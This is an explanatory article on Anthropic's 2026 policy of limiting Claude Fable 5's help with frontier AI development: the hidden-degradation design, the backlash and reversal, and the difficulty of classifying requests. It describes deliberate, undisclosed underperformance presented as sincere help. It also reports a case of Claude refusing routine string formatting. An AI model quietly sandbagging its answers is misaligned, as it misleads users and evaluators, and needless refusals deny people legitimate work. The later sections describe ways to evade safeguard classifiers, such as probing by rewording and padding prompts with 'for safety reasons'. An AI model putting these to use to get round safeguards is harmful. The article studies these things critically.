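# Withholding AI research ability from publicly released models

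## The case for withholding AI research ability

Withholding AI research ability means releasing an AI model while limiting how much it helps users build other AI models. The model still writes software, drafts contracts and explains chemistry, but when someone asks it to help train a competing model, it refuses, gives weaker help or passes the request to a less capable model. The purpose is to slow the spread of this ability to other developers, some of whom may take fewer precautions. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, adopted the practice in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5.

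### What AI research consists of

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. To set them, a developer collects and filters an enormous body of text and code, then writes training code that gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the material well. This stage, called pretraining, is far too big for one machine, so engineers spread it over thousands of specialised chips. Keeping those chips exchanging results without stalling is a distributed computing problem that occupies whole teams. The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant. Throughout the process, researchers run experiments, often on small models, to decide which data or methods to use in a full-sized run, and evaluations to find out what the resulting model can do.

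*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) defines AI research and development as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including the design and manufacture of better chips. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop with academics, officials and staff of leading AI companies. It divides the daily work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide how to allocate scarce computing power. Engineers write and debug the code for experiments, look for efficiency gains and build datasets. A model's AI research ability is its capacity to help with any of this work, from a single coding task to a whole research project.

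Models first proved useful for engineering. One workshop participant, an employee of a leading AI company, had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Developers also use models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers.

By mid-2026 the help went well beyond that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a test the company repeats with each new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result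 does not mean Claude can make the training of real models 52 times faster. In another trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

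Judgment about which problems matter remained the most clearly human part of the work. Anthropic also tested part of this judgment, using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path. It showed Claude the work up to that point and had a separate Claude compare Claude's proposed next step with the researcher's. Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

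### Released models, internal models and diffusion

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can serve the model, keeping the weights on its own computers and answering requests over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes it an open-weight model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release decisions, notes that a company that serves its model can monitor use, cut off a customer or withdraw the model entirely, but that once people have the weights, they can modify the safeguards directly and nobody can recall the copies.

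An internal model is one that only the developer's staff can use. Most released models begin as internal ones, and Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. An internal model can have the same weights as a released one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, those two models share the same weights. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, while a small number of vetted partners got Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. A company can therefore sell a restricted version of a model and keep a less restricted one for itself.

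Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was commercial, because selling such a model would help a company's competitors. A shortage of computing power came up in 10 interviews, and security or the wish to avoid diffusion in only 6.

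Diffusion is the spread of an ability from the first developers that have it to others. According to Commey, an outsider can gain the ability by developing it independently, stealing the weights, profiting from a leak, buying access through an intermediary, waiting for a rival or foreign company to release something comparable, or distilling the model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that the copy may reproduce the original's core capabilities without its safety measures. The copy's quality depends partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing power it has.

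Closing one route to an ability delays outsiders less when they have more routes left. Commey treats each route as having a constant chance per year of succeeding, independently of the others. An outsider gets the ability when the first route succeeds, so the rates add up (λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + …) and the expected wait is 1/λ years. In the study's baseline, which is an illustration and not a measurement, well-resourced adversaries have a combined rate of 0.95 a year, giving an expected wait of about 1.05 years. Closing a route that supplies a third of that rate would raise the expected wait to about 1.6 years, while closing one that supplies a twentieth would add about three weeks.

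### The argument in six premises

The case for withholding rests on six claims:

1. Released models speed up AI development by outsiders.
2. That makes harm likelier, because some outsiders have weaker safeguards.
3. A developer can tell AI research apart from other work.
4. It can suppress the ability without spoiling the rest of the model.
5. The suppression survives attempts to undo it.
6. The delay is worth its costs.

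All six have to hold to some extent, though few are all-or-nothing. For example, a restriction that determined users can evade with a month's work still delays them by a month.

Premise 1 can be true in several ways. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic named three ways its models might help other developers move faster. First, others might distil the models, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent. Second, intellectual property might leak, or rivals might infer how to improve their own models by studying Claude. Third, Anthropic's success might speed up everyone, either by showing that AI is profitable, which attracts investment, or by reserving computing power, which encourages suppliers to build more. The list omits the plainest case, in which a rival's engineers ask Claude to help with their training code, though elsewhere in the report Anthropic said it believed other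 frontier developers would use Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. Anthropic's August report does include this case, according to a summary by the blogger thezvi (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*. Withholding also acts most directly on this case. When Anthropic first announced the Fable 5 restriction, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), it cited the ability of recent models "to accelerate their own development".

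Anthropic explained its reasoning for premise 2 in Section 6.1 ("Acceleration dynamics") of the February report. It wrote that even if it keeps the direct risks of its own models low, it may be speeding up others who build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". A footnote gives three reasons why faster progress could be dangerous in general. It leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to teach researchers something but not yet capable enough to pose the later risks. It also leaves fewer rounds in which to improve safety measures before AI becomes very strong, and less opportunity for the rest of the world to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it.

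The same footnote also lists possible benefits of acceleration. It might preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. It might make highly advanced AI more likely to come from training methods similar to today's, which Anthropic thinks tend to avoid the kind of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. It might also bring about advanced AI before computing hardware is as plentiful as it could be. If hardware were that plentiful, progress could be even faster and imbalances of power greater.

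Anthropic wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether speeding up AI development raises or lowers risk overall, or whether it does more good than harm. It called these effects inherently hard to quantify and treated them as a caveat to its finding that the risks from its own models were low. The June system card cites this section as the reason for restricting Fable 5, though Anthropic said there that it was still uncertain how severe the risks were.

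This reasoning combines two worries, one about the pace of AI research and the other about who sets it. Any rival that gets faster with Claude's help, even a careful one, leaves everyone less time to prepare, and a careless rival also releases a poorly guarded model. Premise 2 relies on the careless rival. Toner and colleagues describe a danger that applies to both kinds of rival, which is that as AI takes over more of the research, people see and understand less of it, even inside the company doing the work.

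Premises 3 and 4 are about precision. The usual tool for withholding an ability is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. Anthropic says its classifiers "narrowly target" frontier model development, such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design, and should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research. This works only if requests that advance a frontier model look different from those that do not. But research engineers spend much of their day writing code, fixing bugs and making programs run faster, as do engineers at banks. One scientist whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development).

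That closeness also bears on premise 4, because even if the restricted work is cleanly defined, it may depend on the same skills that make the model worth buying. A developer can try to remove those skills from the weights, train the model to decline certain requests, or block requests before they reach the model. Each option puts different parts of the model's ordinary usefulness at risk.

Premise 5 depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Users of a served model can reword a request or break a forbidden project into innocent-looking pieces, but the developer can watch for this and respond. Users of an open-weight model can fine-tune the restriction away on their own machines. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the default safeguards of an open-weight model, and credits those safeguards only with deterring casual misuse.

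Premise 6 concerns the balance between the remaining benefit of withholding and its drawbacks. The benefit is a delay, which affects only people without another good route to the same ability; the well-funded and the unscrupulous may have several. The drawbacks are that the restriction blocks or slows the legitimate work of some users, including AI safety researchers, and deprives smaller developers of a tool that the company's own staff keep. Toner and colleagues add a drawback for the public, which is that the wider the gap between the models inside companies and those outside, the harder it becomes for outsiders to help manage the risks effectively.

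### Withholding one ability or a whole model

A developer worried about diffusion could also keep the entire model to itself. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) connects that decision with the model's ability to find flaws in computer networks. In August the company disclosed a stronger internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). Possible reasons, thezvi suggests, are that Anthropic worried Model 2 would speed up others or that it built the model for specialised internal tasks.

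The argument for withholding a whole model is simpler. The developer doesn't have to distinguish AI research from banking software, or remove one skill while leaving the others intact, and the only safeguard that can fail is the security of the weights. But withholding the model also gives up all the income and all the benefit to users. Losing the income would be hard on companies that depend on investors, and financial pressure was the most common reason Field and colleagues' interviewees gave for expecting public release, coming up in 10 interviews. Withholding a single ability is meant to keep most of the sales while providing less help with AI research. Companies could also sell a weaker model distilled from a stronger internal one, as one interviewee expected.

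### Slowing the spread or slowing the frontier

A company that withholds AI research ability from its public models does not slow its own progress. Its staff still use the unrestricted model to build the next one, so if the company is in the lead, the world's most advanced AI arrives no later than it otherwise would. When Anthropic disclosed Model 2, Axios noted that the company was not slowing development broadly. Withholding slows the spread of AI research ability, which may widen the gap between the leader and everyone else.

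Slowing frontier development would hold back the leading developers too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two forms of pacing. One company can decide to put safety ahead of speed, or developers across the field can make arrangements to prevent a race to the bottom. Field-wide arrangements are much harder to bring about. In its June essay, Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are easy to hide, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who was in front.

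Anthropic's main worry about a slowdown in AI development is that the least cautious developers would use it to catch up. Withholding AI research ability, if it worked, would take away one of their ways of doing so, and a leader that chose to slow down would have less to fear from those behind it. But a leader that did not slow down would pull further ahead.

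## Anthropic's 2026 restriction on frontier model development

### Earlier ways of holding back

Before 2026, a developer worried about misuse of a model usually held back the whole model. OpenAI did so in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model unusually fluent for its time. It published a small version, warned that people might use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation, and released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. The delay gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse. Its concerns were about the text GPT-2 could produce, and the model was far too weak to help anyone build a better one.

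Developers have also relied on contracts. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and OpenAI and Google have similar clauses. A company can have such a clause without filtering any requests. But although firms with legal departments will obey it, it won't stop a lab that opens accounts under false names. Anthropic gave this as a reason for also enforcing the rule through classifiers in Fable 5, which it wrote would avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

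The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the fictional scenario *AI 2027* had predicted Anthropic's restriction for the first quarter of 2026, which made the company only three months late. The scenario supports this claim only loosely. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a company called OpenBrain, whose internal model Agent-1 is especially good at AI research and helps the company improve its algorithms 50% faster. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public in early 2026, and the chapter covering the release describes no attempt to weaken the model's research skills first.

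The closest thing to a prediction is a footnote to that chapter. OpenBrain cites the danger of automated AI research as a reason not to inform the public, and a gap starts to open between the company's internal and public models. The footnote adds that this reverses the concern of safety researchers, who mainly feared companies using such models internally. So for early 2026, the scenario predicted the justification correctly but attached it to a different policy.

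### The hidden limits of 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic described new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would get a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The post did not mention a further restriction, on AI development. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The card is 319 pages long. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but a blog post by Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original wording. The original passage covered requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development" and gave the same examples as the later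 version, from pretraining pipelines to chip design.

Unlike the other safeguards, these would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or adding a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Mowshowitz quotes a further sentence in which Anthropic promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

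Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 of a public document but did not disclose whether it had applied the policy to a particular answer. A customer whose training code came back slower than expected could not know whether the task was difficult for Fable 5 or Anthropic had restricted the model.

### The backlash

Protests began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions from open-source researchers who had long criticised Anthropic and from safety experts who usually side with it. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" that the company could secretly take away his access to the best models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it gave credibility to people who think AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

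Most of this anger was about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was within its power to impose the cybersecurity and biology filters, which notify users when triggered. He found the filters oversensitive but called Anthropic intellectually consistent for imposing them. He called only the passage on AI development damaging.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist before leaving the company, objected that the restriction reached too far. He imagined Claude telling people who use AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease that it was "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". Anthropic's description of the restriction implies that this should rarely happen, because a model that reads tumour scans is not a frontier language model. Fable 5's biology classifier was much more likely to interfere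 with such work, but users were notified when it did. Under the hidden design, users would not have been notified of the AI research restriction, so a cancer researcher would have had to trust Anthropic's description of it.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, criticized the restriction's logic. He argued that Anthropic, then the top lab, was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed instead that the lab with the top-ranked model promise not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else got access (Fortune, 2026). "By definition," he wrote, "this means the frontier doesn't advance."

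Howard's plan might not slow progress at all if there are several strong labs. When a rival uses the top model to build a better one, the frontier advances and the duty to abstain passes to that rival, so the labs could take turns in the lead. The plan would also spread AI research ability as widely as possible, which is what Anthropic was trying to prevent. The criticism behind the plan is stronger than the plan itself, and *AI 2027* makes much the same complaint about OpenBrain in the footnote.

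### The reversal

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the release, and said flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity. It apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced a statement in which the company explained its original decision. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn where it triggers, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly and shipped quickly, with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake). The company warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

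Willison welcomed the change but said it would be "a whole lot better" if Anthropic dropped the whole category of refusals. Anthropic didn't. According to Mowshowitz, the company said that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, likewise describes the restrictions as a way to keep Chinese labs out, and remarks that the loudest complaints came from Anthropic's own side. (The article says the hidden limits rerouted requests to Opus 4.8. The original card said that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model".)

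Anthropic published the revised system card on 11 June. It describes the new fallback and drops the 0.03% estimate. Anthropic says it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner, and will work on precision afterwards. The card still has a section on the welfare concerns that the hidden version raised for the model. Its heading calls the restriction "competitive use safeguards", a name that suits a commercial purpose at least as well as a safety one.

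### How the open version works

The restriction now works differently in Anthropic's own apps and in software that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* covers the apps. It gives distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernels for "certain non-standard chips" as examples of restricted work. A kernel is a small program that carries out one mathematical operation on a chip as fast as possible, and a lab that cannot buy the usual chips has to write many of them. The page no longer mentions pretraining pipelines, which were Anthropic's first example in June, but it does not present its list as complete.

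When a classifier flags a request, Claude reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation, displays a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off the automatic switch, a flagged request pauses the conversation so they can reword it. The classifiers check everything Claude reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so a user can trigger one with text someone else wrote.

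Other companies reach Claude through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. By default, the API blocks requests that could help develop competing models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, explains that the response is marked as a refusal in the category "frontier_llm". The guide says harmless machine learning work can also trigger this refusal. A programmer can send the blocked request to a weaker model, or ask Anthropic's servers to do this automatically.

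Anthropic charges for these refusals, even when the model has produced no output, in order "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 10,000 test requests of 400 tokens each would cost $40, which is too little to deter a serious lab. Tests that include a large body of code would cost more. Anthropic's monitoring may be a stronger deterrent. By default the company keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

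Users may still not see the switch, because Anthropic reports it to the company that runs the software and lets that company decide whether to tell them. In a forum thread for the code editor Cursor, *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user suspected that some runs had gone to Opus without notice. The reply confirmed that the editor had no indicator and would keep showing the request as Fable 5, so the user would have to check the usage records.

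### Where it applies in December 2026

Anthropic has also applied the restriction to later models. Its help page lists both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which came out in September. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* extends the restriction to Opus 5.5, a model in the company's cheaper line. Flagged requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, which has no such restriction.

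Fable 5.2, the newest version, probably has the restriction too, but the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, mentions safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry but none for AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the two models differ only in their safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity". Neither source confirms the restriction or rules it out. Anthropic also left it out of the Fable 5 launch post, when it already existed. The introduction to the Fable 5.1 system card gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples, although the help page confirms that Fable 5.1 has the restriction. It would be odd for Anthropic to lift the restriction from its strongest public model and keep it on Opus 5.5.

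If so, Anthropic withholds help with the infrastructure of very large models but still sells help with machine learning in general. The Fable 5.2 page advertises the model for machine learning research, including running experiments in a loop, removing parts of a system to see what they contribute, and improving a score.

A lab that triggers the classifier on Opus 5.5 still gets answers about frontier development from Opus 5, which is also a strong model, so the restriction withholds only the difference in ability between the two. Anthropic says it sets each model's safeguards in line with its capability. If it keeps upgrading the fallback as new models arrive, outsiders will eventually get the help that is restricted today. Under hidden degradation, Anthropic could have made the help as poor as it liked.

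### Hidden or open

The best argument for hiding the restriction is that a visible block helps people evade it. Mowshowitz calls such a block an oracle, because someone who wants help with a forbidden project can keep rewording the request and learn from each reply whether that wording got through. To stop this, the developer has to flag many requests that merely resemble forbidden ones. Mowshowitz gives examples from users, though he suspects they were mostly joking. One reported that Fable 5 helped with his research as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve", a trick that someone with worse intentions could also use.

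Evaders can't tell immediately whether a hidden restriction has affected their request, but they can find out by measuring the model's performance. Suppose Fable 5 normally completes a certain engineering task 70% of the time, and the hidden limits reduce this to 50%. A lab could submit the task both as frontier work and disguised as ordinary software, then compare the results. It would need about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, whereas a visible block would be apparent after one request. That many runs would be a nuisance for a lone programmer, but companies that train models routinely repeat tests this way to evaluate them. Hiding the restriction is therefore least effective against well-resourced labs abroad, the users Anthropic most wanted to stop.

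Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the hidden version was much worse, because it also harms people whose requests are unaffected. He writes that affecting only 0.03% of requests is good, but that if people worry about 3% of requests, and suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd, this does more harm than openly downgrading 0.3%. These figures are illustrative, and he does not measure how many people worried. He reports that many Twitter users were sure the true rate was far above 0.03%. Nobody outside Anthropic could have proved those users wrong while the limits stayed hidden.

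The suspicion was hardly reasonable for a typical customer. If one answer in 20 is disappointing for ordinary reasons, and Anthropic also weakened 0.03% of answers, it would be to blame for about one disappointing answer in 170.

Anthropic did not expect the limits to affect all organisations equally. If 0.03% of traffic is affected and all of it comes from 0.1% of organisations, the limits affect about 30% of those organisations' requests, assuming they send an average number. If they send ten times the average, the limits affect 3% of their requests and would still cause well over a third of their disappointing answers. A bank could safely ignore the limits, but a group doing serious work on training infrastructure had to consider them, with no way of finding out whether it was in the affected 0.1%.

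A deliberately weak answer can also do more damage than a refusal, because a user who would otherwise have gone elsewhere may build on plausible but inferior code for weeks or draw a false conclusion from the experiment. Outside evaluators testing how well Fable 5 could do AI research would also have reported scores that were too low, since they would have been measuring the model with the hidden limits in place. Such tests are partly meant to warn people about what AI can do, so a safety measure that makes them inaccurate reduces safety in one way.

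The hidden limits were also in tension with Anthropic's own risk assessment. One danger examined in the system card is that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, which would normally be a sign that a model had gone wrong. For one day, Anthropic had a policy of quietly making Claude less useful for some of that research. This was the company's decision rather than the model acting on its own, but a customer who found odd flaws in Claude's work could not have told which was the cause. When Anthropic revised the card, it removed a footnote from the discussion of this danger, saying that the footnote concerned models with the earlier safeguards and was no longer relevant.

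Mowshowitz replies to the angriest critics that every AI company already inhibits some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, for instance to keep them from being sexual or violent, so the dispute is only over how much they do it. This is partly right, since training shapes all of a model's answers and no company can list every effect. But a reader can usually tell when a love story leaves out sex. Someone who asks for the fastest possible training code and gets something slower, presented as a sincere attempt, has no such clue. The Fable 5 limits depended on customers not noticing them, which is why "sabotage" seemed a fair word to people who tolerate refusals every day.

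Events since June suggest that Anthropic could make a visible classifier fairly narrow within three months, and that hiding the limits had mainly saved it time. Anthropic had predicted more false positives once the restriction was visible. By September, however, it was charging for refusals in this category because, it said, the category's false positive rate was among the lowest.

"Lowest" is relative to other categories such as cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells users to expect frequent fallbacks, and the company has published no figure to replace the 0.03%. It also hasn't said how many people evade the restriction, though making it visible was expected to make evasion easier. Companies that use the API can now measure mistaken refusals themselves by logging every refusal, reading the requests behind them and counting how many were harmless.

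Anthropic could also pay more attention to who is asking. Mowshowitz suggests removing offenders from Fable, banning their accounts, or keeping a list of approved users. A list would ease the conflict between narrowness and secrecy, because the company could keep broad restrictions for unknown users and lift them for people it has checked. Anthropic already lets security teams and life scientists apply for verification to get looser restrictions, and it considers "account trust signals" when it refines its safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5. Its help pages describe no such programme for AI researchers, who can report a mistaken block and wait for the classifier to improve.

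## Telling AI research apart from ordinary technical work

For Anthropic's restriction to work as intended, a classifier must distinguish requests that help build a frontier model from a far larger volume of similar-looking technical work. How hard this is depends on what Anthropic counts as AI research, and the company has described the restricted work in several ways.

### Anthropic's definitions

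The broadest description is in Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbid customers to build competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the launch, calls this clause absurdly broad. Read literally, the clause might cover a bakery that trains a program to forecast bread sales, though a court could read it as covering only models that compete with Claude.

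The system card is much narrower, since it mentions only frontier language models. Anthropic narrowed the target further in a statement to the news site The Register. According to Silicon Canals' summary of the statement, the company meant data pipelines at frontier scale and kernels for certain non-standard chips, and was concerned about foreign adversaries.

This description combines a topic (data pipelines and kernels), a size (frontier scale) and a user (foreign adversaries). A developer could use any one of these to decide what to block, but each would block some harmless work and allow some of the work Anthropic wants to stop.

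The classifier also has to apply the definition correctly. Fable 5 switched one commenter on the essay to Opus 4.8 while they were checking and trying to fix suspect mathematics in a published machine learning preprint, which is very different work from building a pretraining pipeline.

### What AI research shares with other work

Much of the work of training a language model is also done in other fields. Search engines collect billions of web pages and remove the duplicates. People who run large weather simulations have to keep data moving between machines, save their progress and recover when a chip fails. Most of the calculation in training is matrix multiplication, which graphics and physics programs also use. Comparing two versions of a model takes ordinary statistics, for example to see that a gap between 71% and 73% on a test of 1,000 questions could easily be luck.

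Some knowledge is specific to AI research. Researchers have to know how to mix web text, code and books in the training data, how to divide a language model's layers among chips, and how to choose the many settings that control training. They fit curves to the results of small runs to predict how well a large one will turn out, because the large one may cost too much to repeat. They also have to judge which experiments are worth the computing time.

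A classifier can often recognise specialised AI research by its vocabulary, but such research is only part of a lab's work. For example, an engineer might ask why a program freezes when 64 machines exchange large arrays. This is a networking question, and the answer is just as useful to the lab whether or not the engineer mentions a model.

Ordinary technical work can also be mistaken for AI research when a request is full of AI vocabulary. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, give an example from their work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help format strings of text, a routine programming task. The strings described scenarios for testing AI models, and Claude refused, objecting to research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities.

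Claude often receives more than the question, which helps the classifier. A programmer who uses Claude as a coding agent gives it access to the whole project, and a folder full of training code shows what a networking problem is for. A lab can hide this by copying the code it wants help with into a separate project, but that takes time and makes the help worse because Claude has less context.

### Five hard cases

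The following cases are difficult because they use the methods of AI research without being obvious attempts to build a rival to Claude:

- **The travel firm.** Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, trained its search models himself. One turns text into lists of numbers so that the app can find similar items, and another puts the results in order.
- **The university group.** It compares optimisers on small language models. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of training data.
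- **The biologist.** She trains a model on protein sequences, and it learns to predict missing amino acids much as a language model predicts missing words.
- **The GPU engineer.** He speeds up the code that serves a finished model to customers on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models.
- **The safety researcher.** She trains a small model to lie so that she can test whether a lie detector catches it.

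| Case | Line by topic | Line by scale | Line by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel firm | Allowed by the system card, arguably forbidden by the terms of service | Allowed | Harmless, but too small for anyone to have checked |
| University group | Probably restricted, since optimisers are central to pretraining | Allowed, though the results may work at large scale | Easy to verify, but publishes its results |
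| Biologist | Allowed in principle, but her code looks like language model training | Allowed unless the model is enormous | Easy to verify |
| GPU engineer | Depends on the chip | Unclear, because the same code can run on one chip or thousands | Depends on the employer |
| Safety researcher | Usually allowed, though close to the line | Allowed | Easy to verify at an institute, harder if independent |

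### Drawing the line by topic

A rule based on topic is the easiest to apply, because the classifier needs only the text itself. It works best for topics that few people outside AI research have an innocent reason to ask about, such as AI chip design.

Judging by topic works badly for the university group, which studies exactly what a frontier lab wants to know about. *Understanding AI* reported that critics feared the restrictions would prevent academic research. Anthropic could reply that its definition covers only frontier models, but it would then be judging by more than topic.

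A biologist training a protein model can use the same libraries, optimiser and division of work among chips as someone training a language model. The main difference may be in the code that loads the data. If she asks for help only with the shared code, a classifier may have little evidence that her work is biology.

In practice, she would probably lose Fable's help for another reason. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 still fell back to Opus 5 for molecular design and other subjects, and was not yet usable for professional biology research. She could apply for verification to get looser biology safeguards, but her requests might then trigger the AI research classifier. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, with its safeguards in place, it turned off only the cybersecurity classifiers.

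Ready objects that lists of topics go out of date. He writes that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, was a frontier research project five years ago, and that he is now adapting it for a self-funded travel start-up. A rule based on techniques would therefore cover more ordinary companies every year. He is right about techniques, but his own models are nowhere near frontier language models, so Anthropic's definition doesn't cover his work. Because the definition uses the word "frontier", what it covers can change as the field advances.

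The GPU engineer's work is closer to AI research. At Fable 5's launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the model's filters were affecting its "GPU inference research and programming" (inference means running a finished model), according to Futurism. The Next Web (2026) interpreted this as Fable 5 degrading the firm's work. With the AI research limits still hidden, it is hard to know what happened. SemiAnalysis may have triggered a different classifier, or inferred the interference from poor answers.

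Any company that hosts an open-weight model wants it to run faster. So does a lab training a new model, because one common training method has the model produce huge numbers of practice answers and then reinforces the good ones. Faster serving code makes that cheaper. In its examples, Anthropic separates the two uses by hardware, restricting kernels for "certain non-standard chips". This rule is practical because code written for a chip usually names the chip or uses its special instructions. It also singles out users indirectly, by the chips they have to use. But depending on which chips Anthropic has in mind, it could affect an American start-up writing software for its own chip.

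### Drawing the line by scale

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If the university group trains a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 80 million times as many. A restriction with the same threshold would not affect the university group, the travel firm, or the safety researcher.

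Checking for signs of large-scale computing could still catch requests for some of the most valuable help. When 10,000 chips run together, something fails so often that engineers have to design the whole system around failures. Few organisations have this problem, and it is awkward to ask for detailed help with it while hiding the number of chips involved.

But Anthropic can't see the customer's computers. It has to infer the scale from settings in the code, which the customer can change after getting the help. For the GPU engineer, the settings may not be relevant, because an efficient kernel does the same job on every chip that runs it.

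A more serious weakness of a restriction based on scale is that researchers make discoveries at small scale and use them at large scale. In 2024 the programmer Keller Jordan and collaborators developed an optimiser called Muon, largely through a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible. A year later the Chinese lab Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. The restriction would have let a model help with all the original work. A rival could likewise get help with much of its research while staying below the threshold.

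### Drawing the line by user

A rival lab and a university can send identical requests, which a developer can tell apart only by knowing who sent them. The developer could block known rivals, or give full access only to people it has approved.

Blocking known rivals would not affect any of the five cases, unless the GPU engineer works for one. But, like the terms of service, it would do little against a lab that gets access under false names or through contractors. The essay on Fable's safeguards suggests that even identifying competitors among customers is difficult, because AI researchers and engineers everywhere use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

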